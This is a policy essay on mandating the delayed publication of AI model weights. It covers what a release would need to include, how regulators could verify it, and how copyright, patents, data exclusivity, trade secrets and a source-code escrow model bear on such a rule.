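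Developers may also just leave copyleft material out, as GPT-NL's builders did with Wikipedia. They were unsure whether training on it would force them to put the whole model under a share-alike licence. Drabczyk and Tarkowski say that leaving it out significantly reduced the quality of the data. GPT-NL is one cautious public project, but a company whose model is worth billions would probably make the same choice, since copyleft code makes up perhaps a tenth of the code available. Copyleft would open a closed model only if the developer could not do without the material, or had already used it and was taken to court.

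### Does training on public data justify public weights?

Several of these proposals reflect a feeling that the models partly belong to the public. Developers trained them on text, pictures and answers from millions of people, most of whom were not paid and did not know their work would be used this way. DebateOS's *This House would mandate open-source release of any AI model* (2026), a motion for a practice debate, gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that the outputs should be collective because the inputs were. The opposing side replies that the chips and the engineering were private, and that training GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million.

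The factual premise is largely right. Grogan, a harsh critic of the big laboratories, calls their basic training data "the shared commons of the public internet", open to any team willing to process it. OpenAI told the British government that it would be "impossible" to train modern systems without copyrighted material.

What follows from this is less clear. A reader who learns chemistry from a public library doesn't owe the library her patents. Training also doesn't use up the text, which remains available to the next developer. The best reply to this comparison is that the library's authors mostly agreed to have readers, whereas few people who posted on a forum in 2012 agreed to supply a machine that might compete with them for work. That supports a complaint about lack of consent, but publishing the weights doesn't fix that. Someone who objected to one company using her writing may object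 more if every company can use a model trained on it.

The reply from private investment is also incomplete. The model could not exist without both the chips and the text, so supplying one of them doesn't entitle either side to everything. This suggests dividing the model's value between the developer and the public. Immediate publication would give the public nearly all of the model's exclusive value, while permanent secrecy leaves it all with the developer. A copyright-style rule would let the developer keep the model exclusive for a time and then open it to the public, so the public-data argument supports such a rule better than it supports release at launch.

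It also applies to less of the model than its supporters tend to assume. Developers first train a base model on huge quantities of mostly public text, then refine it with examples and ratings from paid workers or their own customers. Public authorship gives the public its strongest claim on the base model. But a base model published alone is less useful to ordinary people than the finished product, and it lacks the later training to refuse dangerous requests.

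A rule triggered by the use of public data would also encourage developers to avoid that data. Those with enough money could license text from large publishers instead and keep their weights unpublished. Their payments would go to a few companies with archives to sell, and people who post on forums would get nothing.

Most of the people who wrote the training text could not use the weights. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that published weights are useless to everyone but a small elite with the money, chips and engineers to run them. They propose that private developers be "encouraged (or required)" to make commitments on openness, and that public funding help pay for running and adapting models. Without that funding, the cloud companies that rent out servers would be the first to gain from a release, although competition among them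 might lower prices for their customers.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, start from the same debt but propose repaying it with money. Large technology companies whose models used public data would pay into a fund, and every American would receive an equal share, since working out who contributed to which output would be invasive and close to impossible. A dividend would reach people who will never download a model, and unlike publishing weights, it wouldn't make a dangerous model impossible to recall. But it would leave the companies in control of their models, which is what many supporters of open weights object to. It would also pay only Americans, though people all over the world wrote the training text.

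## What would have to be published, and how compliance could be checked

Hanff would put an entire unlawfully trained model into the public domain, and the petitioners would open old models, but neither proposal lists the files a developer would have to hand over. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), divide AI into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application, and human labour. A developer can open or close most of these separately. Nobel and colleagues complain that policymakers usually call a whole model open or closed based only on its weights.

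That shortcut causes few problems in a ban. Nobody can run a model without its weights, so a law can keep a model closed by keeping its weights secret. But weights alone aren't enough to run a model. If a statute required developers to publish only the weights, a developer that disliked the law could publish a file nobody could use. The EU's AI Act already has a similar gap. According to Nobel and colleagues, it favours certain models with openly licensed weights without requiring their developers to disclose training data or fine-tuning methods.

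### What each part is for

| Part | What it does | What an outsider can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store what the model learned | Run or fine-tune the model |
| Architecture and configuration | Specify how the layers use the weights | Run the model, short of reconstructing the design |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered fragments and back | Enter a question or read the answer |
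| Inference code | Runs the model on particular chips | Run it without writing new code |
| System prompts, tools and filters | Shape the finished product | Reproduce the product's behaviour |
| Fine-tuned variants | Adapt the model to chat, coding or one customer | Get those versions without more training |
| Training code | Controls how the model learns | Repeat the training |
| Training data | Supplies what the model learns from | Trace a fault to its source, or retrain with a new design |

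Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why the second and third rows matter. AMD (2026), which makes chips that can run K3, counted 497,220 blocks of numbers in the published files. An engineer could probably guess a conventional design from the blocks' names and shapes, but K3's design is new. Moonshot's download page for K3's successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives loading instructions that run custom code supplied with the weights. The tokenizer is a table of about 160,000 text fragments, each with its own number. Without it, a user would get a list of numbers in reply. The table is tiny compared with the weights, so a developer has no practical reason to leave it out.

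Outsiders can write their own inference code, but they often make mistakes. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot reported that its earlier K2 model performed inconsistently from one hosting company to another. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that documents the K3 model, explains that K3 needs its own earlier reasoning sent back with each new message because Moonshot trained it that way. A host that discards the reasoning to save money will get worse answers from the same weights. A useful release therefore needs instructions and some reference results for users to check their copies against.

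System prompts are instructions that the developer adds to the user's message. xAI once used one to tell its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days, as Nobel and colleagues recount, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". The weights alone would not have explained this, so an investigator would have needed the prompt. Someone building a different product on Grok's weights would not need it, because they would write their own. Developers also seem able to replace the software that lets a model use tools. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent software and 67.3 with another program, mini-SWE-agent. A law would therefore have to cover system prompts and tool software only if it were meant to let people audit products, rather than just use models. Auditors might have to see the safety filters in confidence, because publishing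 the filters would help people evade them.

The disagreement is sharpest over training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argued that people who have only the weights can tinker with a model but can't rebuild it, just as nobody can work out a cake's exact recipe from the cake. They wrote that no engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into the next leading model. That claim now looks too strong. In the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top, which raised its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%. Any rival could have downloaded K3 and tried the same, although it would have needed a lot of computing power and its own set of training tasks. Moonshot had prepared tasks for hundreds of fields.

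Withholding the training data is a bigger obstacle to research into a model's biases. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that developers should release the code, the tools and either the data or a description of it thorough enough to audit. Requiring a description is more realistic, because publishing the data would mean republishing other people's books and personal information.

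To be useful, a release would have to include at least the final weights, the architecture, the tokenizer, working inference code, instructions, reference results and permission to use them all. Moonshot came close to this voluntarily. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the company published a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure alongside K3's weights.

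### Which model the duty covers

Developers save many copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and keep training after a model goes on sale. K3 went on sale on 16 July 2026, and K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, along with a faster "Highspeed" version. If a law gave developers two years of exclusivity and each update restarted that period for the whole product, a company that updated its model every three months would never have to publish anything. Each version therefore needs its own two-year period, starting on the day customers first get it. Storing every version would be cheap. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so even weekly versions would need only about 81 terabytes a year, which fits on a handful of hard drives.

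The law should also define a model by its weights rather than by its product name. If Highspeed is K3.1 Pro running on more chips, the developer would have nothing more to publish, but if it has different weights, the developer would have to publish those too. Variants fine-tuned for one business customer should probably be exempt, since they may contain that customer's private data.

Products that route requests between models are harder to define. K3 picks 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, for each token, but it is clearly one model because Moonshot trained the experts together and they work only as a unit. A commercial service may instead send easy questions to a cheap model and hard or sensitive ones to another. In a comparison with K3, Moonshot reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in one coding benchmark, which appears to mean that another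 model took over. If a law named only the main model, a developer could move its most valuable work to an unnamed one. The duty to publish would therefore have to cover every set of weights that answers customers' requests. For the public to reproduce the service, it would also have to cover the rules for choosing among them.

Whether the duty covers models that a laboratory uses only internally depends on what triggers it. The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law both use the amount of computation in training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* gives the thresholds as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively. A release duty triggered by training would cover internal models, including failed experiments and models a laboratory had judged too dangerous to sell. A duty triggered by sale would exempt all of these, and might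 lead some developers to keep their best models off the market.

Computation is also a poor guide to which models are worth having. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on almost 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. If the publication rule used that threshold, a company could train a model of that quality without having to publish its weights.

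### Complying in form only

A developer could technically comply by publishing a worse model than the one it sells. It might release an early checkpoint, or store each weight with fewer bits, which makes the files smaller and the model less accurate. A developer whose service used 16 bits could publish a two-bit version and claim, with some justification, to have published its weights. Some models are trained to work at low precision, such as Moonshot's K3, which stores most of its weights in a four-bit format. The statute should therefore require developers to publish weights at the precision they use to serve customers.

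Some weakening of a published model is defensible. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. If a developer makes such a cut in both the version it sells and the version it publishes, the public gets the same model as its customers. If it cuts only the published version, its motive may be safety or profit, and a regulator would have to decide which. The regulator could ask for evidence that the removed ability is dangerous and test whether the cut also damaged harmless abilities.

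A developer could also publish every file but use the licence to keep competitors from using the model. Moonshot AI lets anyone use K3 internally without charge, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Meta's Llama licence has a much higher threshold, requiring a special licence only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

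Moonshot published K3 by choice and can set its own terms, but under a mandate, a clause like this would let a developer decide which large competitors could host its model. A mandate should therefore include permission to run, modify and redistribute the model and to sell access to it. Ordinary open-source licences mostly grant these permissions already, and 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, use permissive ones. But the MIT licence has no explicit patent terms, and it's uncertain whether copyright protects weights. A statute could avoid both problems by barring developers from suing anyone for using the published files.

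### Checking a release

On launch day, the developer would have to compute a cryptographic hash of its files and lodge it with the regulator. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make another file with the same string or reconstruct the file from the string. The regulator could therefore publish the hash without revealing the weights. One machine could hash all of K3 in about an hour.

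On the release date, anyone could hash the published files and compare the results with the hashes lodged at launch. A match would prove that the developer had these exact files on launch day. It would not prove that the files were complete, that they worked, or that any customer had ever used them, because a developer could lodge the hash of a weak model and sell access to a better one. The regulator should accept only one set of hashes per version, since a developer that lodged several could decide later which files to publish. A mismatch might be innocent, because saving the same numbers in a different file format changes the hash. If the developer lost the files, they could be recovered from a deposited copy of the weights but not from a hash.

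To check that the published weights are the ones behind the service, the regulator would have to compare answers from both. The comparison would have to be statistical, because models choose words partly at random, and small differences between servers can change an answer even when the randomness is off. At launch the regulator would have a hash but no weights to run, and by the time the weights were published the developer might have withdrawn the service. The regulator could therefore buy answers through ordinary customer accounts while the model was on sale, store them, and test them against the weights after publication.

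Researchers have built suitable tests to catch hosting companies that advertise one model and run another. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from Meta's published weights. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) would work on stored answers. The auditor uses the published weights to calculate how likely the words in each answer are. Honest differences in settings raise or lower the likelihood of all the answers together, whereas answers from a different model stand out individually.

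This test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a different model wrote one answer in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. If repeated tests are independent, running it twice would detect the substitution in those settings at least 1 − 0.31² ≈ 90% of the time, but the chance of accusing an honest developer could rise to 13%. A positive result would therefore justify an investigation but not a fine.

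System prompts cause false alarms too. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that comparing texts can falsely flag an honest provider because its prompt differs. Its proposed method compares which tools a model picks for a task, and in all 630 pairs of models tested, it detected when one model had been substituted for the other. A regulator could also require access to the service without a system prompt, but the developer would then know which requests came from the regulator.

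The main weakness of comparing answers is that a pass shows only that the answers the regulator bought probably came from the published weights. A developer that recognised the regulator's accounts could give them the published model and everyone else a better one, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Some researchers favour hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the software and weights it has loaded. This would show what one machine was running, but inspectors would still have to establish that no other machines were answering customers.

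A release can pass all these checks and still be unusable. The regulator could ask an independent team to reproduce the developer's test scores using only the published files. Moonshot offers a similar check to hosts of its open models. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists the scores Moonshot's own service achieves, such as 98.4% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, so that hosts can run the same tests on their copies. The regulator would need to keep some of its questions secret, or a developer could train a weak release to do well on the known ones. A low score would not prove cheating, because the team might have set up the model badly.

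### Who could run the published files

K3 shows how much memory a current large model needs. It has 2.78 trillion parameters. The file sizes AMD lists imply that about 2.72 trillion of them are in the four-bit format, which takes 4.25 bits per weight including scaling factors, and that the other 57 billion take 16 bits, or two bytes, each:

2.72 × 10¹² × 4.25 ÷ 8 + 5.7 × 10¹⁰ × 2 ≈ 1.56 × 10¹² bytes,

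or 1.56 terabytes. At 16 bits throughout, K3 would need 5.56 terabytes. Although the model uses only about 103 billion parameters for any one token, the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory.

AMD fitted K3 onto a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, which together hold about 2.5 terabytes. The model could also run on older 80-gigabyte chips, but it would need at least twenty. At $12.29 per chip per hour, the price in the analog-model budget, eight chips would cost about $98 an hour, or $860,000 a year, though the price of newer chips may differ. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, and less for input. On output charges alone, a buyer would have to generate about 6.5 million tokens an hour, day and night, before running its own server became cheaper.

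In *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a Hugging Face user suggests holding the weights in the ordinary memory of an old two-processor server. The server would have to read about 140 gigabytes of weights for each token, and its memory supplies at most 410 gigabytes a second, so K3 would produce about three tokens a second at best. Adding a graphics card, as the user proposes, would speed this up. The setup might be fast enough for a researcher willing to wait, but not for a busy office.

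Cloud companies, large businesses, governments and well-funded universities would use a release this size directly, and everyone else would rent access from a host. Seven providers were already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published its weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

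## How copyright works, and how far it fits model weights

A delayed release mandate borrows from copyright the idea that exclusive rights should end on a known date. But the mandate also requires publication, which copyright law does not. Developers also probably have no copyright in their weights, so a legislator couldn't create the rule just by shortening the copyright term.

### The copyright bargain

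Copyright covers original works fixed in a tangible medium, according to *AI and Copyright in the US* (2026), and a computer file counts as such a medium. To be original, a work need only be the author's own creation rather than a copy and show a little creativity. Anyone may use ideas, facts and general information, as Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) notes. For example, the author of a chemistry textbook can stop people from copying her explanations, but not from using the chemistry.

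Copyright now begins as soon as an author writes down or otherwise records a work. The first federal copyright act, of 1790, required an author to register the title and deliver a copy to the government, in return for 14 years of protection, renewable once. Congress removed the last general link between copyright and publication in 1976, so an unpublished diary has the same protection as a published book.

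While a copyright lasts, its owner can stop others from copying the work, adapting it, distributing copies or performing it in public, subject to exceptions such as fair use. The owner can't stop someone who writes the same thing independently. In the United States and the EU, the usual term is the author's life plus 70 years. For works that an American company's employees create, it is 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. Once the term ends, anyone who has a copy may reproduce it.

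This works well for a film or a novel, since the public has had copies all along, but less well for software. Programmers write source code, which people can read and change, and a program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Copyright covers both, and a company can sell the object code for the whole term while keeping the source code secret. Microsoft's American copyright in Windows 95 will run out at the end of 2090. Anyone will then be free to copy the old discs, but Microsoft still won't have to publish the source code.

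Registering a copyright reveals little more. American owners generally must register before they can sue, and they must deposit part of the work. For a program, the Copyright Office accepts the first and last 25 pages of source code with trade secrets blacked out. Any part of the deposit that becomes public loses its trade-secret status, according to a legal guide carried by Mondaq, so owners have good reason to submit as little as possible.

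Customers of a closed AI model don't even have the object code. If a copyright in its weights expired, they could legally copy the weights but wouldn't have the file.

### Patents and medicines

In exchange for a patent, an inventor must describe the invention in the application well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing. The patent lasts up to 20 years from filing and applies even to people who independently come up with the same invention.

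Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), whose American chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, describes how this duty works for AI. In *Ex parte Allen*, the American patent appeal board rejected claims because the application disclosed neither the algorithm nor how it produced its scores. In *Ex parte Kirti*, it upheld claims from an applicant who had identified the type of model, the training inputs and outputs, and the training method. Applicants don't have to deposit their training data. Readers may therefore learn from a patent how to train a similar model at their own expense, without receiving a trained one.

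Patent law sometimes requires an inventor to supply the invention itself, which makes it a working precedent for depositing weights. An inventor often can't describe a new microbe well enough for a reader to recreate it. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the inventor can instead deposit a living sample with a recognised collection, and in the United States the public can obtain samples once the patent issues. Weights present the same difficulty, because the only useful way to describe a trillion numbers is to list them.

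Medicines have a third system, called data exclusivity. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to run clinical trials and send the results to a regulator. For a fixed term, data exclusivity stops makers of generic copies from skipping the trials and relying on the regulator's earlier finding that the drug is safe and effective. In the United States, the term is five years for a new chemical drug and twelve for a biological one, such as an antibody. When the term ends, a generic maker has to show only that its version is equivalent. A rival can run its own trials at any time.

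| | Copyright | Patent | Data exclusivity | Delayed release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder hands over | Nothing, unless it registers | A description that others could follow | Trial results, to the regulator | The weights, to a trustee |
| When others benefit from it | At expiry, if they have a copy | They can read it early and use it at expiry | At expiry, usually without seeing the data | At expiry |
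| Does it block independent work? | No | Yes | No | No |
| American term | 95 years for a company's published work | 20 years from filing | 5 or 12 years | Probably a few years at most |
| Safety exception | None | The government can order secrecy | No generic copies of a drug withdrawn as unsafe | Needs one |

A weights mandate is closest to a patent on the most important point, because both require disclosure in exchange for exclusivity. But an inventor can disclose early because the law stops readers from using what they learn. A legislator could try the same with weights, requiring publication at launch and forbidding commercial use by others for, say, two years. Researchers would get the model two years sooner. However, the developer would have to find infringers running the file on private servers, some in countries that didn't recognise its right, and anyone who wanted to use the model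 for a crime would have it from the first day.

Keeping the weights secret until the term ends is much easier to enforce. The rule then takes little from copyright beyond a familiar name and looks more like data exclusivity, in which an official body holds a valuable file for a few years while rivals remain free to do the expensive work themselves.

### Does anyone own a set of weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American copyright doesn't protect weights in most cases. Their first reason is authorship. The Copyright Office requires a person to have exercised creative control over a work, and it compares prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, because engineers choose the data and the method but the training program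 sets the individual weights.

The human-author rule stands for now. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an appeals court refused copyright for a picture that Stephen Thaler said his machine had made on its own, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the law firm Finnegan. *Thaler* is limited evidence about weights because he had named the machine as the sole author, whereas a developer would name its engineers. The developer could also cite photography. A camera produces the picture automatically, but the Supreme Court has accepted since 1884 that a photographer who arranges the scene is the picture's author.

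The other objection, that weights are functional, is harder to answer. American copyright doesn't extend to a procedure, process, system or method of operation. Weights determine how a machine turns an input into an output, and nobody reads them for what they express. A developer's best reply is that nobody reads object code either, and courts have treated copying it as infringement since *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates something a programmer wrote by hand, so the object code still carries human expression. Training is not a translation in that sense, because no engineer can trace a weight back to lines of source code, as a programmer usually can with a stretch of object code.

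A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, as the editor of an anthology can. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court refused copyright to an ordinary telephone directory for lack of creativity, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting everything available on the internet is any more creative. To extend the claim to the weights, the developer would also have to argue that its model contains the dataset, as authors suing the developer already do. Copyright may well protect the software that runs the model, but rivals can write their own.

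According to Chambers, no American decision had squarely held that copyright protects model weights by mid-2026. Weights alone are also unlikely to qualify for a patent, because bare numbers fall outside the categories that patent law covers. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) considers copyright's exclusion of functional systems deliberate, but argues that developers have used other means to gain exclusive control over what their models learn.

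European copyright law presents similar obstacles. In the *BSA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a component isn't original where its technical function dictates its form. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, suggests that the EU's separate database right might protect weights instead. That right requires no creativity, and it gives 15 years of protection to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents.

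However, money spent on creating the contents doesn't count. In a 2004 case about horse racing, the Court refused to count the cost of drawing up lists of runners. The blog post argues that training merely collects and organises weights, because they are only numbers and so already existed. But every digital file is a string of numbers, so by this argument nobody would ever create one. A database must also consist of independent items that keep their value when someone takes them out. The Court read that requirement generously in a case about maps, but one weight out of a trillion has no obvious value.

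If the EU database right applied, only makers based in the EU would have it, so Mistral could claim it but Moonshot couldn't. A substantial new investment in changing the contents starts a new 15-year term. A developer that kept retraining its model might therefore never lose protection, unless a court treated each version as a separate database.

The most direct ruling on copied weights comes from China. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, trained a model to turn selfies into cartoon characters, using pictures hand-drawn by its artists. A rival app, B612, later offered a similar effect, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the two models' architecture and internal data were nearly identical. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court ruled for Douyin in March 2025 under unfair competition law, not copyright law. The court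 relied on Douyin's investment, the commercial advantage Douyin had gained and the rival's breach of business ethics. This kind of protection has no expiry date, so a law requiring developers to publish weights would have to end it expressly.

### Other people's works inside the model

Even if a developer owns no copyright in its weights, other people may own copyright in material stored in them. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports the court's central holding that a model that has memorised song lyrics contains a reproduction of them. Under the ruling, the EU's exception for computer analysis covered preparing the training data but not the training itself. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, adds that the court ordered OpenAI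 to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal is pending.

The same month, a British court reached a different result, on different facts, in Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *Getty Fails in the UK Courts in Its Secondary Copyright Infringement Claims*, the High Court accepted that an intangible file could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy of the work, and it found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* notes that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal.

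Higher courts have only begun to address these questions. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice took the view that training involves reproducing protected works, but called the question hypothetical in that case. In the United States, an appeals court in September 2026 upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a former legal research rival, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Ross had used Thomson Reuters' material to build a directly competing tool, which most language models are not.

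If the Munich ruling stands, a release law could require a developer to publish weights that German courts forbid it to copy. Everyone who downloaded the weights could be infringing too. The law would therefore have to shield those who publish or use the weights from claims over memorised text, or make developers remove the text first. A shield would be simpler, but songwriters would lose the power to have the copies deleted and would have a fair claim to payment.

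### Secrecy, contracts and a missing bargain

Copyright probably doesn't help developers, so they rely on secrecy. Under American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it isn't generally known or readily ascertainable, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* applies this definition to the weights of frontier models, which developers guard with encryption and tight limits on access. Protection can last forever, but it ends if the information becomes public, and it doesn't stop a rival from developing the same thing independently.

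Contracts protect a developer less well than copyright does, because they bind only the people who agree to them. Meta makes people accept its licence before they download Llama from the official source. But Henderson and Lemley point out that users regularly re-upload open models elsewhere with the licence changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies of Llama may not have agreed to any terms, and Meta would struggle to sue them if copyright doesn't cover the weights.

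Henderson and Lemley also argue that federal copyright law may override contracts that try to recreate copyright for material Congress left free. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), a federal court in California held in March 2026 that copyright law didn't displace Reddit's state-law claims against Anthropic over AI training, and sent the claims back to state court. The ruling gives developers some encouragement, but it concerns a website's content and doesn't establish that the terms of a model licence would survive.

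For a closed developer, a copyright-style rule would set an end date for a secret that could otherwise last indefinitely, rather than shorten a copyright. Authors and inventors get a legal right in exchange for the limits on it. A closed developer would get nothing new in exchange unless the law also created a new right.

Developers would probably value protection from distillation more than any other right. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by training on ChatGPT's outputs. The article on Mondaq compares R1's reported training cost of about $6 million with more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5. The smaller figure leaves out most of DeepSeek's research and equipment, so the two aren't comparable, but they show why developers worry.

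Copyright is a poor basis for a right against distillation, because purely machine-written answers have no copyright and many developers assign any rights they have in them to their users. Data exclusivity is a better basis. Like a generic drug maker, a distiller relies on results that somebody else paid for but does not copy the original product. A statute could forbid large-scale training of a competing model on another developer's outputs for a fixed term, while leaving rivals free to train models in other ways.

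This right would have drawbacks. Machine-written text is all over the internet, so an honest developer could train on a rival's outputs by accident and struggle to prove that it was an accident. Henderson and Lemley oppose private bans on competing models because they restrict competition and discourage research, and a statutory ban could do the same. American courts would also have little power over a distiller in Beijing unless it wanted American customers. A right that couldn't be enforced would not adequately compensate a developer for publishing a frontier model's weights.

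### Stallman's escrow proposal

The closest precedent in software is an idea that Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, proposed in 2009 in response to the Swedish Pirate Party's plan to cut the copyright term for commercial use to five years. Stallman supported shorter copyright in general, but in *How the Swedish Pirate Party Platform Backfires on Free Software* he objected that this change would be lopsided. After five years, a company could use formerly copyleft code in its secret programs, because the licence that obliged it to share would no longer apply. Free-software developers would get nothing back, since the company would still be hiding its own source code. It could even build in a "time bomb" that stopped the program from working after five years, leaving the public with a file that didn't run.

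Stallman proposed that companies place a program's source code in escrow with a third party when they released the program, and that the code enter the public domain five years later. Others suggested a longer copyright term for free software instead. Stallman thought ten years would be enough, but the party's leaders disliked making an exception. Another suggestion was to give any work a longer term the more freedom its owner gave the public. Stallman would have accepted any of these, but preferred escrow because it treated free and proprietary software alike.

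Pirate Party Finland replied that the harm would affect too few cases to justify a special law. Each new version of a program gets its own copyright, and few developers want the old version when a corrected one exists. The party considered even a term of five to ten years "excruciatingly long" for software. By 2012 the Swedish party's position included a 20-year commercial term for works whose owners registered them. *Stallman Endorses Pirate Party Position on Trademarks, Patent and Copyright Monopolies* (2012) described registration as a possible legal basis for source-code escrow, since the state could refuse the longer term to anyone who didn't deposit the code.

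Stallman's argument applies even more strongly to closed models, whose users have no file at all. Under the proposal, a company would have to deposit its code when it released the program to customers. A closed developer never releases its model to anyone, so its duty would have to begin when customers first get access to the service.

Published weights would also fall short of Stallman's standard because, under such a rule, developers could still withhold the training code and data, which are the nearest equivalent to source code.

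### A model rule for weights

With that change, the escrow proposal becomes a rule in three stages.

1. **Deposit.** On the day customers first get access to a version, the developer gives a trustee the weights and everything else needed to run them.
2. **Exclusive term.** For a fixed period, the trustee keeps the deposit secret and the developer alone may sell access to that version. Rivals may train their own models.
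3. **Release.** When the term ends, the trustee publishes the deposit, and the developer loses every legal claim against people who use it.

Suppose the term is two years and a company launches a model on 1 March 2027, then an improved version on 1 September. The trustee publishes the first on 1 March 2029 and the second on 1 September 2029. If the company goes bankrupt or withdraws the first version in 2028, the publication dates stay the same.

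The deposit also makes compliance easier to check. A trustee can load the deposited model onto an isolated server in the first week and compare its answers with those of the live service, which a regulator that holds only a hash cannot do. If the developer has left out the tokenizer, the trustee can demand it while the engineers who built it still work there.

A trustee that held every frontier model would be a major target for thieves. The developer could encrypt each deposit and split the key among three institutions so that any two could reconstruct it but none could alone. This would protect the files in storage, but while the trustee was testing a model, it would need the same security as the developer's servers.

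The Finnish objection about old versions can be quantified. If a developer releases a new version every *m* months and the term is *T* months, the newest public version is always between *T* and *T* + *m* months old. With quarterly releases and a two-year term, the newest public model would be 24 to 27 months old, and the trustee would hold about eight newer ones. A shorter term makes the public's copy more useful but the developer's exclusivity less valuable. The right length depends on how quickly developers earn back what they spend.

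During the term, the developer could rely mostly on secrecy, and would need a new legal right mainly if the weights leaked. Trade secret law would still let it sue the thief, but it might have no claim against companies that innocently downloaded the file after it had spread widely. A statutory right against commercial copying would last until the release date even if the weights leaked.

The rule could also be optional. Developers that registered their models would get the statutory rights and accept the release date, while the others would rely on secrecy, just as inventors choose between patents and trade secrets. According to Chambers, secrecy is often more attractive, and developers commonly patent a few improvements while keeping their weights confidential. An optional rule would probably appeal most to companies that already publish weights and want licences they can enforce. Closed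 laboratories with good security would have little reason to join, so a government that wanted their weights published would have to make the rule compulsory.

### Where copyright stops being a guide

The comparison with copyright holds for costs, since a novel and a model are both expensive to make and cheap to copy. If competitors could copy either one on the first day, whoever paid for it might earn nothing. Because the protection is temporary, others can eventually build on the work. Under the deposit rule, as under copyright, rivals would also be free to make something similar from scratch.

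The freedom to reuse ideas is worth less for models than for books. Long copyright terms are tolerable partly because copyright doesn't cover ideas, so anyone with a laptop can write another story about a whale. Weights are valuable for what they do, and training a model from scratch to do the same things may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A university or a small company could therefore rarely use its right to train an equivalent frontier model independently.

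A well-funded rival can independently build a comparable model, which weakens the developer's exclusivity in a way that has no parallel in literature. Nobody else will independently write *Beloved*, so its owner has no exact competitor. A lab with the best model may have several close competitors within months, as Kimi K3 showed, although the White House attributes this partly to distillation. By the time a model's term ends, the public may already have an open substitute, in which case the release would do less good and the developer would lose less.

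Copyright's term also fits model weights poorly. *Steamboat Willie*, an early Mickey Mouse film, was still in demand when it entered the American public domain in 2024, 95 years after the end of its publication year. On the same terms, a company's 2026 model would enter the public domain at the end of 2121. Even the five years in Stallman's proposal would outlast the commercial life of most language models.

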